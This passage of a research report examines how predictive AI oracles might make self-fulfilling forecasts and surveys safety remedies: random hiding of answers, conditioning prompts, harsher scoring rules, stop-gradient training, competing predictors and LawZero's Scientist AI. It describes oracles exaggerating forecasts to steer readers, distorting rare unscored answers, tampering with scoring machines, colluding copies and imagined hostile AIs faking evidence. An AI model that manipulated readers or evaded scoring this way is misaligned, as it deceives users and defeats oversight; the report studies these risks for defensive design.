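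People also have to carry on without the answer when the draw hides it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors still test the treatment in that case. In Hudson's intensive care unit, suppose the staff give no extra care when they see no forecast. The counterfactual oracle then forecasts a 90% risk of death, and staff who see this forecast give extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%.

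Of 1,000 such patients, about 207 would die at a 1% hiding rate: 198 of the 990 whose forecasts the staff saw, and nine of the ten whose forecasts were hidden. If the staff saw every forecast, 200 would die. An oracle that chose the best-scoring forecast, 70%, would lead to 900 deaths. The counterfactual oracle would lead to far fewer deaths than the score-seeking one, but to train it, a hospital would have to withhold warnings about ten patients from its staff, and about seven of those patients would die as a result.

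Heitzig objects to asking what would happen if the answer were never read. Someone who has read the answer can't be in that world, so if the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes the wrong world. This is a fair objection for the 26 companies, since an investor would want to know the actual profit. But the hospital staff need to know what will happen if they do nothing, and a prediction about the world where they never read the answer gives them that information.

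Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen after people have read the answer, as do Bengio and colleagues. When no forecast would be accurate once published, the separate code in Bengio and colleagues' design can pick one that comes close. If it measured closeness in percentage points, it would announce 70% in this hospital, and 90% of patients would die.

### How a hidden answer leaks

People who ask important questions want the answers, so they may ask in another way if the draw hides one. For example, if it hides the oracle's forecast of a bank run, the newspaper's editor may ask whether the bank will still be open at the end of the month. The draw has a 99% chance of allowing this second answer. If it does, depositors read essentially the hidden forecast, and the automatic system scores that forecast against an outcome the depositors have influenced.

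If the editor always asks again, 99% of the scored cases are contaminated in this way. As long as the oracle's two answers agree, the hidden answer is again scored by S(p, f(p)). Ordinary training would make both answers drift from 50% toward the fixed point at 10%, as repeated forecasts did earlier. A developer who chose between versions of the oracle by score would favour the one that announced that a run was certain.

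Hudson and Treutlein see rewording as one case of a wider problem, since the answers to different questions can be logically connected. A forecast of the bank's share price, or of a run on its main lender, also reveals part of the hidden answer. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after an erasure.

Their design does allow a partial fix. A single draw can cover many questions, with the scores added together, so a developer could hide all the answers about the bank together. Somebody would have to decide which questions are about the bank, and the newspaper would have to go without those answers until the month ended. People would be most tempted to break the rule on the questions that matter most, which are also the ones readers react to most.

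### Imagining the hidden case instead of creating it

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasure into the oracle's model of the world, so real users always see the answer. The oracle predicts what would happen if they saw a blank screen instead, then displays the text that best describes that outcome.

The records contain no cases of people seeing a blank screen, so the proposed remedy is to learn from cases where they got an answer to an unrelated question, which told them just as little about the event being predicted. For the newspaper, these would be days when it printed a harvest forecast and nothing about the bank. The two situations don't match perfectly, because a blank space where the bank forecast usually appears may alarm depositors. People in the imagined world may also consult a second oracle when the first one's screen is blank, which would make the answer harder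 to interpret in the real world.

Alternatively, the oracle could predict a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world would have no blank space to explain, but they would want an oracle and might build one, with the results described earlier. Predicting a world where nobody can build an oracle avoids this problem. Hudson and Treutlein object that such a world is very different from ours. It might still produce useful research on AI safety, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the release of dangerous AI, because it would have no dangerous AI. Hudson and Treutlein also don't know how to train an oracle to predict such a world, since no random draw can move a question into a world without oracles.

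If we imagine a simpler oracle replacing the real one, the imagined world stays close to ours and people in it still have a prediction to read. A developer could also train the real oracle to predict this world. On a random 1% of days, the newspaper would print the simple oracle's number, and the automatic system would score the real oracle on those days only. The editor would have less reason to ask again, though probably still some. The drawback is that the forecast depends on the choice of replacement, which was enough to reverse the forecast in the hospital case.

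### Prompts that describe an unlikely world

A developer can describe the imagined world in a language model's prompt. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning, because a model that predicts text well should produce the most likely continuation in a world where the prompt had really appeared.

The obvious prompt describes people who own a powerful predictor and never look at its output. Hubinger and colleagues consider this prompt dangerous because people are unlikely to ignore such a machine. The model may therefore predict that a deceptive AI has already taken over, which would explain why they ignore it.

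They think it is better for the developers to make a real commitment that nobody will read the output if a quantum device produces a particular random number. The prompt then describes people who made the same commitment and got that number. Their behaviour is no longer strange, because the model's own developers did the same, although getting that number is still unlikely.

This would work well if a prompt could establish that the draw was fair. But a prompt can only supply observations, such as a log file with the number in it, and a hostile AI could have faked the log. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to the existence of a hidden hostile AI, and treats it as certain that such an AI would fake the draw. The table shows what the model should conclude from the log.

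| Chance that a fair draw hides the output | Probability that a hostile AI faked it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

The danger exists even if the model has no bad goals. If it predicts that a hostile AI controls the world described in the prompt, an accurate continuation is whatever that AI would want people to read. Real users would then read the model's best guess at a message designed to manipulate them.

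Developers can keep the suspicion low by choosing a likely draw. But they must have really made the commitment or been willing to make it, so a draw that hides half the outputs in the prompt should hide half of them in reality too. Other unlikely details in the prompt add to the suspicion. If the draw has a 1 in 100 chance and the prompt also describes an independent scientific breakthrough with a 1 in 100 chance, the combination is as suspicious as a 1 in 10,000 draw.

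The same arithmetic applies to simulations. A lucky number is what one would expect if somebody had staged the scene, so the model may conclude that its data come from a simulation whose operators can alter events. Hubinger and colleagues add that the people in the predicted world might also notice their strange luck, suspect that they are being simulated, and behave differently.

Hiding answers at random in the real world avoids the false premise, because some answers really are hidden, but it doesn't remove the suspicion altogether. Wei Dai worries that an oracle trained this way might believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will change its training signal at some chosen moment, or that a hostile AI on the real Earth will take over the signal. In either case, the oracle might output whatever it expects those operators or that AI to reward.

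Another reason Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about the random-number commitment is that other AI systems may forecast the hidden output. They are somewhat more hopeful about prompts that rule out powerful AI. Such a prompt might describe a disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international supply chains or a steep rise in the price of computing. None of these events is too far-fetched, and each would slow AI development.

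However, the limit shown in the table applies here too. Once the events in the prompt are less likely than a hostile AI that already exists and can fake the evidence, the model should assign the hostile AI the higher probability. These prompts also suit some uses much better than others. For example, if the prompt describes a country that has just lost its chip supply, the predicted chance of a bank run there is of little use to a depositor in a country that still has its supply.

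### Asking only about the past

A prediction can't affect what has already happened, so Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking the predictor only about the past. This is meant for getting work out of the predictor, such as the research that a group of scientists would have produced in different circumstances. It doesn't help the newspaper, which wants to know about next month.

In the first version, developers ask only about the period between the end of the training data and the completion of the model. If the data end in June and the developers finish the model in December, they can ask about those six months. The training data don't cover that period, so the model's knowledge can't contradict the prompt. But six months is short for a research project, and ending the data earlier to lengthen the period means giving up recent information.

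In the second version, developers train the model on all the data and ask about a past that differs from the real one. They could describe a world where chip factories burned down in 2015 and ask what safety researchers had published ten years later. This allows much longer projects. It also lowers the probability the model assigns to a hostile AI, because one is less likely to have existed in 2015 than today. If that probability starts at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true raises it to only 1%.

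But the model's training data contains evidence that the factories didn't burn down. Given the prompt, the model might predict what would have followed if they had, which is what the developers want. It might instead predict text that fits a work of fiction, or a historical record that an AI has tampered with. Hubinger and colleagues consider the second version very promising if the model generalises well, but they don't know whether it would.

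Both versions face the problem that the model has information about its own existence. It may have learned its own size and the amount of its training data, and it may treat these as fixed facts that every prediction has to fit. If the prompt asks about the world after the fires, the model could infer that chip production must have recovered quickly, since otherwise nobody could have built it. The predicted world would then contain the AI that the prompt was supposed to exclude.

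Keeping to the six months before the model's completion doesn't fully solve this. The developers might have finished early in an imagined world, and the model may lack information about how long they took in the real one. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be tolerable if the resulting prophecies fulfilled themselves only in the imagined world, but a prophecy that fulfilled itself in many worlds could still do harm in ours.

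The model must also treat the events in question as past. If it treats the current year as 2015, it may also treat its prediction as able to affect what happens next. Even a model that gets the date right can treat its choice as evidence about what similar models predicted at the time, as in the earlier example of the bank in 2024.

### Real motives behind answers about imagined worlds

Hudson and Treutlein claim that a counterfactual oracle is safer than one that predicts the real world "exactly insofar as it introduces consequence-blindness". The difficulty is that an oracle could answer a question about an imagined world in order to affect the real one, as someone might pick a winner between Harry Potter and Superman to impress friends.

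Suppose the newspaper's oracle correctly calculates that the chance of a run would be 50% if nobody read its forecast, but reports 60% so that an alarmed editor will ask more questions, like the non-myopic predictors that advised the ministry. Hudson and Treutlein think that asking about a world where nobody reads the forecast then adds no safety.

They are right about the motive, and the wording of the question doesn't remove it. But random hiding penalizes acting on it. The oracle can't tell which answers the draw will hide, so it exaggerates in the scored cases too, where each exaggeration adds 0.01 to its expected penalty. After 10,000 questions and 100 scored cases, a steady bias of ten percentage points would be about twice the standard error, enough for a developer to suspect it and for training to begin correcting it.

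This protection is weak against rare manipulation. If an oracle distorted only one answer in 10,000, at a moment when it mattered enormously, there would be a 99% chance that nobody scored that answer. Answers about worlds that no draw can produce, such as one without oracles, are never scored. Hudson and Treutlein note that training might teach the oracle to describe an imagined world that is easier to predict, since nobody can check the description.

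They distinguish two kinds of oracle that could answer about an imagined world. One understands its real situation but aims to describe a different one, and the other falsely believes that nobody will read its answers. They prefer the second, because an oracle that doesn't know it has readers can't try to influence them, but it is much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove the model's knowledge of its own role, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never work out that role, perhaps even from the simple fact that machines can make predictions. Random hiding seems more likely to produce the first kind, which could still have a motive to influence its readers.

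The discussion under Wei Dai's essay raised a similar difficulty about training. The researcher Alex Turner objected that the automatic scoring system is a physical machine, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Wei Dai first replied that developers should aim for a model that tries to minimize the true distance between its answer and the outcome, not the number the machine records. But if such a model escaped its confinement, it could also reduce the true distance by changing the outcome. Developers would therefore need a model that acts as though it had no influence on the outcome even when it does. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure that training could find one.

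## Scoring rules that remove the reward for influence

A developer who wants forecasts about the real world, where people read the forecasts, can keep the same question and change the scoring. Several proposals are meant to stop a predictor from scoring better when its forecast makes an event more certain.

### Harsher rules for a single predictor

A rule that punished small errors more severely than the squared-error penalty does would leave less room for exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that on yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how strongly readers react, a developer can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to the true chance. If each one-point change in the forecast moves the chance by less than one point, a rule can also keep the forecast that close to the fixed point.

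The proof uses an exponential rule. Up to a constant factor, a forecaster who announces p earns

e^(Kp) · (1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens, and e^(Kp) · (1 − Kp) if it doesn't,

where K is a number the developer chooses. When readers react, the best forecast overshoots the true chance by the strength of their reaction divided by K. In the running example, where readers move the chance by 0.4 points per point of forecast, setting K to 40 cuts the overshoot from 12 points to one. The forecaster announces 61.7%, and the true chance is 60.7%.

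However, such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With K at 40, the penalty for the same misreport is about 55 times as large when the true chance is 60% as when it is 50%, and about 79 trillion times as large at 90% as at 10%. A model trained this way would get almost no correction on unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half.

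They also prove that this is unavoidable for any rule with such a guarantee. The ratio between the largest and smallest penalty for a given misreport grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks, even among probabilities between 25% and 75%. It also grows exponentially with the strength of the reactions the rule must withstand. Their formula for the minimum ratio is loose when the requirements are modest. For reactions of 0.4 and a tolerance of one point, it excludes no rule, but for a tolerance of a tenth of a point, it requires a ratio of at least 3.7 million.

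Even if a developer accepted these stakes, the predictor would still choose among fixed points. For the bank, with K at 40, the best-scoring forecast is a 93% chance of a run, which makes a run 92% likely. If the newspaper asked instead whether the bank would survive, the best-scoring forecast under the same rule would be a 91% chance of survival, and the bank would survive about nine times in ten. Both forecasts are accurate to within about a percentage point, but what happens to the bank depends on how the question is worded.

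On questions with three or more possible answers, the guarantee fails. Oesterheld and colleagues show that however tightly readers' reactions are limited, no proper scoring rule can exclude a certain amount of error. When reactions are weak, this error grows at least in proportion to their strength.

Suppose the newspaper asks whether the bank will survive, merge or fail. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle. Under any scoring rule, contours through this triangle, like lines of equal height on a map, join forecasts that would earn the same score if they were accurate. Somewhere in the triangle, a stretch of contour is nearly straight, and a predictor that moves its forecast along it, away from the truth, loses almost nothing. If readers respond by shifting the true chances toward distributions that earn higher scores, the predictor gains from the misreport. With only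 two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line and there is no contour to move along, so a developer can penalize every misreport heavily.

The minimum error that the proof guarantees is small, less than half a percentage point for reactions of 0.4, and a developer could tolerate an error of that size. But a practical rule's error could be larger, and the proof doesn't show how accurate such a rule could be on questions with many answers.

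### Treating the outcome as given

A developer can also keep the ordinary scoring rule and change how training uses it. When the forecast p rises slightly, the expected squared-error penalty changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the strength of readers' reactions. The term 2(p − f(p)) comes from moving the forecast closer to the truth or further from it, and f′(p)(1 − 2p) comes from moving the truth.

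In the running example, the accurate forecast is 60%. At that forecast the terms are 0 and −0.08, so the penalty falls as the forecast rises, and training that uses both terms pushes the forecast up. At 80% the terms are 0.24 and −0.24, which cancel, so training stops changing the forecast.

"Stop-gradient" training removes the term for the forecast's effect on the true chance. Each step adjusts the forecast as if the true chance were constant, and the next step uses the new true chance. At a forecast of 80%, only the 0.24 term remains, and it pushes the forecast back down until it reaches 60%.

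Machine learning researchers call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the outcomes it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the stable forecasts under a strictly proper rule are exactly the fixed points. Repeated training reaches a fixed point under certain conditions, mainly that readers don't react too strongly to forecasts near that point. As with the live training described earlier, selecting among trained versions by their live scores would restore the deleted term.

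The fixed point a stop-gradient predictor reaches doesn't depend on which one scores better. In the earlier case with fixed points at 80% and 30%, a predictor that starts close to 30% stays there, although 80% scores better, as long as readers react mildly to predictions in that region. For the bank, the starting point determines whether the predictor ends up at 10% or 90%, as it did for the two companies' oracles.

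The resulting forecast matches the true chance once people have read it, but it isn't fully blind. Readers' reactions still affect it, because each adjustment responds to outcomes that the previous forecast helped cause. In the running example, a blind predictor that assumed readers had seen 50% would stay at 56%, while the stop-gradient predictor drifts to 60%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for no-regret learning, a standard way to judge a system that makes many forecasts in a row. Regret is the gap between the system's total score and the score that better forecasts would have received. Suppose a predictor keeps announcing 80%, and this makes the true chance 68% each time. Given those outcomes, a forecast of 68% would have cut the expected penalty from 0.232 to 0.218, so the predictor's regret is about 0.014 per question. A predictor that announces 60% has no regret,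 because the true chance is then also 60%, although its expected penalty of 0.24 is higher. Average regret therefore vanishes in the long run exactly when the average prediction error does.

This result depends on holding the outcomes fixed. Other researchers have defined regret by comparing the predictor's score with what a different forecast would have scored, including that forecast's effect on the outcomes. Under that definition, the predictor that announces 60% has regret and the one that announces 80% has none, so avoiding regret again means choosing the best-scoring forecast.

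A prediction market can get close to a fixed point without any change to training. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the public sees a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and each trader is scored on their own. A trader with little weight can barely move the public forecast, so accuracy is almost all that matters to them. In the running example, a single trader would announce 80%, two with equal weight would each announce 65%, and ten would each announce 60.7%. If the ten were copies of one model that treated their choices as linked, they would act as a single trader and announce 80%.

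*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes taking the event's own uncertainty out of the score directly. Suppose a developer applies the same forecast p to n similar cases, and the event happens in a share s of them. The proposed penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for luck, since the observed share rarely equals the true chance. On average, the penalty equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. In the running example, that is 0.0144 for a forecast of 80% and zero for 60%. This holds for any n of two or more, but when n is small, a single penalty can be far from the average and even negative. A lender or a hospital could use this penalty because it sees many similar cases, but the newspaper sees only one outcome from this month's forecast, so it could not.

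### A forecast for each possible action

All of these methods aim at a fixed point, and Hudson's intensive care unit example has none. But the forecast in that example affects patients only through the staff's decision about whether to give extra care. If the staff ask for a separate forecast for each decision, 90% without extra care and 20% with it are both correct, whatever the staff decide.

This creates a new way to improve the score with a false forecast. The staff can observe the result of only one decision, so only the forecast for that decision is scored. Honest forecasts lead the staff to give extra care, and the expected penalty is 0.16. If the predictor instead forecasts that 95% of patients would die with extra care, the staff withhold it. The forecast that 90% would die without extra care then has an expected penalty of only 0.09, and nobody finds out that the forecast for extra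 care was false. Nine in ten patients die, as they did under the best-scoring single forecast.

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single predictor reliably honest. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* adds that when people may respond to forecasts in any way, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong even about the action they take.

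The hospital could avoid this by rewarding the predictor according to how well patients do. The predictor would then gain by guiding the staff to the better action. A bonus for accuracy would also make the forecast for that action exact, provided the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference in value between any two actions. But someone has to put a value on every outcome, a task that oracles were supposed to make unnecessary. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail if an outcome changes what people want or their ability to report it.

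### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution keeps a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and adds a second predictor. Both forecast the result of every action. Once the outcome is known, each receives its own score minus the other's, or minus the average of the others' if there are more than two. Steering people toward a more predictable action, or making the outcome less predictable, changes both scores by the same amount, so neither predictor gains from it.

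In the table, both predictors correctly forecast a 90% risk of death without extra care. They may disagree about the risk with extra care, and the staff go by the more favourable forecast.

| A's forecast with extra care | B's forecast with extra care | Staff's decision | A's penalty | B's penalty | A's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | No extra care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
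| 95% | 20% | Extra care | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |

When both predictors lie, each has a low penalty, but neither scores better than the other. Either could switch to the truth, get the staff to give extra care, and win by 0.56, so the shared lie is unstable.

Hudson proves that this works for any finite list of actions and outcomes. If every predictor is honest, none can gain by changing its own report. In every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports with that property, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true chances, and every predictor is honest about that action. The theorem has four main conditions:

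- There are at least two predictors, and each knows the true chances for every action.
- The scoring rule underneath the competition is strictly proper and treats all outcomes alike.
- Each predictor maximises its own expected joint score and takes the others' reports as fixed.
- For each action, the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast, even when the predictors disagree.

The proof starts from the fact that every predictor expects a joint score of zero in equilibrium. An honest predictor expects at least zero, because no rival can beat the truth on average. Since the joint scores add up to zero, no predictor can expect more than zero either.

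Suppose a forecaster describes an action as better than the best one is, and the decision maker takes it. A rival could report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the decision depends only on the most favourable forecast. The rival would then expect a positive score, which contradicts the starting point. Suppose instead that a forecaster describes the best action as worse than it is. A rival who reported the truth about it would get it chosen, because no other action looks better, and would again expect a positive score. So neither kind of lie can occur in equilibrium.

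Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this competitive form can achieve the result. Such incentives are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and a developer would have to build them in deliberately.

Staff may be unwilling to ignore the gloomier of two forecasts about a dying patient. With two predictors, they can average the forecasts instead. This works if mixing each of two options with the same third option never reverses which one the staff prefer, a standard consistency condition. With three or more predictors, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may not outweigh several gloomy ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson shows that averaging works again if predictors can act in groups, because all the others can then gain by exposing a liar together.

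Under the theorem, predictors have no positive reason to be honest about actions nobody takes. An earlier remedy for single predictors was to take every action with some probability, which in the hospital would mean withholding care from some patients at random. Hudson shows that with competing predictors, the decision maker can limit the randomising to actions they would find acceptable if they knew the true chances, and the predictors are then honest about all of those actions.

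### Experiments with competing predictors

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true chances of the outcomes. A simulated user with random preferences was more likely to choose an action if the forecasts made it look good. Training included the effect of each prediction on the user's choice, so it rewarded manipulation directly.

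Without competition, the model came to predict the outcome of the user's chosen action more accurately than any competing model did, because it steered the user toward predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. When it dropped, the user's results stopped improving, while under competition they kept rising. The manipulation also reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action became, the more it gained by steering the user away from that action.

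In one version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the other, random changes inside the network produced two slightly different predictions, which competed with each other. The two versions prevented manipulation about equally well.

A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate, and compared the two forms of competition with stop-gradient training. Competition between identical copies gave nearly the same results as the stop-gradient. This is as expected, since changing the action cannot change the difference between the scores of two identical predictions, so only the pressure toward accuracy remains. Competition between slightly different predictions removed the manipulation faster than the stop-gradient did and left the model more accurate, but its advantage over competition between identical copies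 could be due to chance. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate prediction gains when the user takes the disputed action, which tests forecasts that would otherwise go unchecked.

The results held when Hudson used the squared-error penalty, averaged the forecasts, added more competitors or first trained the model on historical data. They show that training can remove a manipulative tendency learned in training. The models never had to discover their influence by reasoning, as a capable language model might.

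### Where competition could fail

Two predictors can't both gain by colluding, because their joint scores always add up to zero. Copies of one model are a harder case. Suppose a predictor treats its own report as evidence about its copy's report. Whatever it reports, it expects the copy to report the same, so it expects a joint score of zero. Honest and dishonest forecasts then have the same expected score, and any other motive could decide between them. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that each predictor takes the other's report as fixed, as a causal reasoner would.

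Predictors also lose nothing for mistakes they share. If two models trained on similar data both wrongly predict that extra care won't help, the staff won't give it, and neither model is penalized. A developer could choose predictors that differ more, but the reward for influence returns when one has information the other lacks. Suppose predictor B has no information and answers 50% to every question, and the staff average its forecasts with A's. B's penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting it doesn't change A's incentives.

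If A reports honestly, the staff give extra care and A's joint score is 0.25 − 0.16, or 0.09. If A instead reports that 95% of patients would die with extra care, the averages become 72.5% with extra care and 70% without it, so the staff withhold the care and A's joint score rises to 0.16. Hudson considers unequal information less worrying when both predictions come from the same model, and the experiments support this for small differences. A developer would therefore want competing predictors that have the same information but don't treat their choices as linked, and it isn't clear how to train for both.

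The list of actions may also be incomplete. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast of each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. A prediction that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, which makes the prediction come true. "Extra care" has the same problem, because staff who expect a patient to die may put less effort into it.

Competition still helps inside such a gap, because both predictors benefit equally when an outcome becomes more certain. If two predictors compete on the running example and readers follow the average, it is an equilibrium for both to announce 60%, and neither gains by exaggerating. But self-fulfilling forecasts remain possible, because if both predictors announce the same pessimistic fixed point, neither gains by moving away from it.

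More detailed lists leave less room for this, and Hudson shows that they can still be practical. The decision maker can split the actions in half, ask which half leads to the better result, and repeat with that half. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions. Hudson's proof requires that predictors receive no fixed bonus for answering. The average reward from each later comparison is then zero, so a predictor gains nothing by influencing which question comes next. A separate predictor can shorten the search by guessing which action people will choose, which leaves one comparison between that action and all the rest.

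A list of this kind would not help the newspaper much. Its forecast goes to thousands of depositors who each decide separately, and nobody can commit to a rule for choosing among their actions.

It is also unclear where competition would fit into the training of a language model. During pretraining, the model predicts text that already exists, so its answer can't affect a rival's score. Subtracting that score therefore doesn't change which answer is best or what the model learns. Competition makes a difference only when someone acts on the predictions, and human decisions are slow and expensive to collect. A developer could use simple AI systems as decision makers and mix many invented choices into the training data, or add a stage of such training after pretraining, as in the second experiment. Either way, the model might learn to avoid manipulation only in problems that resemble the invented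 ones.

### Which facts a forecast should depend on

A forecast can depend on facts other than actions. Climate scientists, for example, forecast temperatures separately for different levels of air pollution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, from October 2025, works out which facts make a correct forecast possible when readers react to it.

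If the chosen facts block every path from the forecast to the outcome in a diagram of causes and effects, then the chance of the outcome given those facts doesn't depend on the forecast, so exactly one conditional forecast is correct. If a path stays open, a correct forecast may still exist, depending on how readers react. The diagram can't guarantee one, because some possible pattern of reactions along that path would make every forecast wrong.

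In the Covid example at the start of this report, no single probability of an outbreak could be correct once announced, but a forecast conditional on the authorities' decision can be. It gives a 100% chance of an outbreak without measures and a 0% chance with them, and both numbers stay correct whatever the authorities decide after reading them. If the forecast also led people to stay at home voluntarily, it could affect the outbreak without changing the official measures, so it would have to be conditional on people's behaviour as well.

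In the bank example, conditioning on how many depositors withdraw blocks the path from the forecast to the bank's failure. A forecast conditional on this number could be perfectly correct, but it would tell depositors little more than that the bank will fail if enough of them withdraw.

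## Training that never sees the consequences

Two competing predictors still receive scores that depend on what people do after reading their forecasts. LawZero, a non-profit research institute that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to train a predictor without ever using the results of its released answers. The proposed system, which Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI, centres on a neural network called the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement such as "the bank will suffer a run this month" and estimates the probability that it is true.

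The developer starts with a fixed dataset and a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible account of how the world works before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability each statement should have given the data. Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly, so training adjusts the network to bring its answers closer to it.

Nothing that happens after release may affect the training objective, the updates to the network or the choice of which saved version to keep. A developer who tried three versions on real newspaper readers and kept the most accurate one would break this rule. A later training run may include records of what happened after a release, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

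LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also has to predict the results. The player can be accurate by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. This works only if somebody scores the forecast after the match. If the player's score depended only on past tournaments, losing on purpose would not improve it.

### Separating facts from claims

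Ordinary language models could also learn to influence people by imitating writers such as the central banker mentioned earlier. LawZero's remedy is to label the training data. A measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem counts as a fact. Almost everything else becomes a record of what a particular source said at a particular time.

The dataset would therefore record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward, but it would not record the claim itself as true. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect in *The Scientist AI* that if flat-Earth pages flooded the internet, a system trained this way would learn more about the people who write them without becoming more likely to agree. Similarly, the system would treat a central banker's speech as evidence about the banker and the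 economy, not as an example of how to talk.

Bengio and colleagues specify what this labelling must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. The labelling also addresses only imitation. A predictor that never imitated anyone could still choose its forecasts for their effects, so the proposal needs a separate condition on training.

### Reshuffling the future

Fornasiere and colleagues consider a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. The formal definition of consequence invariance turns this idea into a test:

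1. Take every possible complete history of the world, with its prior probability.
2. Reshuffle the histories so that each takes the place of one with the same past, and no set of histories becomes more or less probable.
3. Translate every question to match. If the reshuffle swaps heads and tails in a future coin toss, "Will it land heads?" becomes "Will it land tails?"
4. Compare the predictor's answers to the original and translated questions. The predictor is consequence-invariant if they are the same for every such reshuffle.

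The predictor's own released answers belong to the future, so a reshuffle can change them too.

A predictor that gives a fair coin a 55% chance of landing heads fails the test. But the test doesn't require equal probabilities for every pair of outcomes. If the past makes rain 70% likely tomorrow, rainy futures are more probable in total than dry ones. No reshuffle can swap all the rainy futures for dry ones, so the test allows a prediction of 70%.

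A training objective is invariant in a similar sense if it gives the same score to any predictor and its reshuffled twin, which answers each question as the original would answer the translated one. The training process is invariant if the chance of moving from one predictor to another equals the chance of moving between their twins. Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the objective and the process, not of the predictor, because a partly trained predictor will make some asymmetric errors by accident. They prove that the posterior is invariant, so training aims at an invariant target. Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that answers 50% to everything is also invariant.

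The definition rules out rewards for consequences. Suppose an objective rates predictor A above an equally accurate predictor B only because releasing A's answers makes heads more likely. After a reshuffle that swaps heads and tails, the objective must rate B's twin above A's twin. But an invariant objective rates each twin the same as its original, so it would have to rate A both above and below B.

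### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the Predictor forecasts the chance that the number will move right. The true chance then equals the forecast, except that it never falls below 25% or rises above 75%. Every forecast between those limits is therefore a fixed point.

A predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting 75% when the number is below 5, 25% when it is above 5, and 50% when it is 5. In the long run, the number would be within one step of 5 about 78% of the time. Every forecast would be exactly right, so an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

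A reshuffle that swaps left and right throughout the future, including in the released forecasts, exposes this steering. An invariant predictor must give a step right from 3 the same probability as a step left from −3. Its forecasts of a step right from 3 and from −3 must therefore add up to 100%, and its forecast of a step right from zero must be 50%.

| What the predictor does | Forecast of a step right at −3 | At 0 | At 3 | Invariant? |
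|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers toward 5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steers toward 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Steers toward 5 from the right of zero and toward −5 from the left | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |
| Always forecasts 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The second row shows a limit that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Zero is its own mirror image, so a predictor can hold the number there and still pass the test. In the third row, the predictor has no overall preference between 5 and −5 but still steers the number toward whichever is on the number's side of zero.

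More symmetry gives more protection. In another version, the number moves around a circle, and a random draw after release sets its starting point. This makes all positions interchangeable, so an invariant predictor must make the same forecast at every position. The predictor could push the number clockwise, but it couldn't make the number stop at a chosen place.

Real events are rarely this symmetrical. A bank run and a quiet month have different causes and different effects on the rest of the economy. A reshuffle could swap some futures that include a run for equally probable futures that don't, but the swap constrains the predictor only on questions that pick out those futures. The constraint therefore depends on symmetries that the system's questions can express. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence "a critical caveat" and leave its analysis for later.

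The result also depends on the prior. The random-walk example assumes that every possible set of forecasts was equally likely before release. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the released forecasts steering the number to 5, a predictor that steered it there would match the posterior and count as invariant. Someone therefore still has to choose the predictor's assumptions about its own answers, as with the fixed prior or simpler oracle that Hudson and Treutlein proposed.

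### How the system forecasts its own effects

Training ignores the effects of released answers, but the Predictor is still supposed to forecast them. Bengio and colleagues make this possible by treating a released answer as something set from outside. The Predictor is then asked, "What is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints 60%?", regardless of what it would have recommended itself.

A printed forecast of 90% would ordinarily be evidence that the bank's books look bad, but not if someone outside set the figure. In that case, the Predictor must leave its beliefs about the past unchanged and consider only how depositors will react. A perfect answer would be the response function f evaluated at the printed number.

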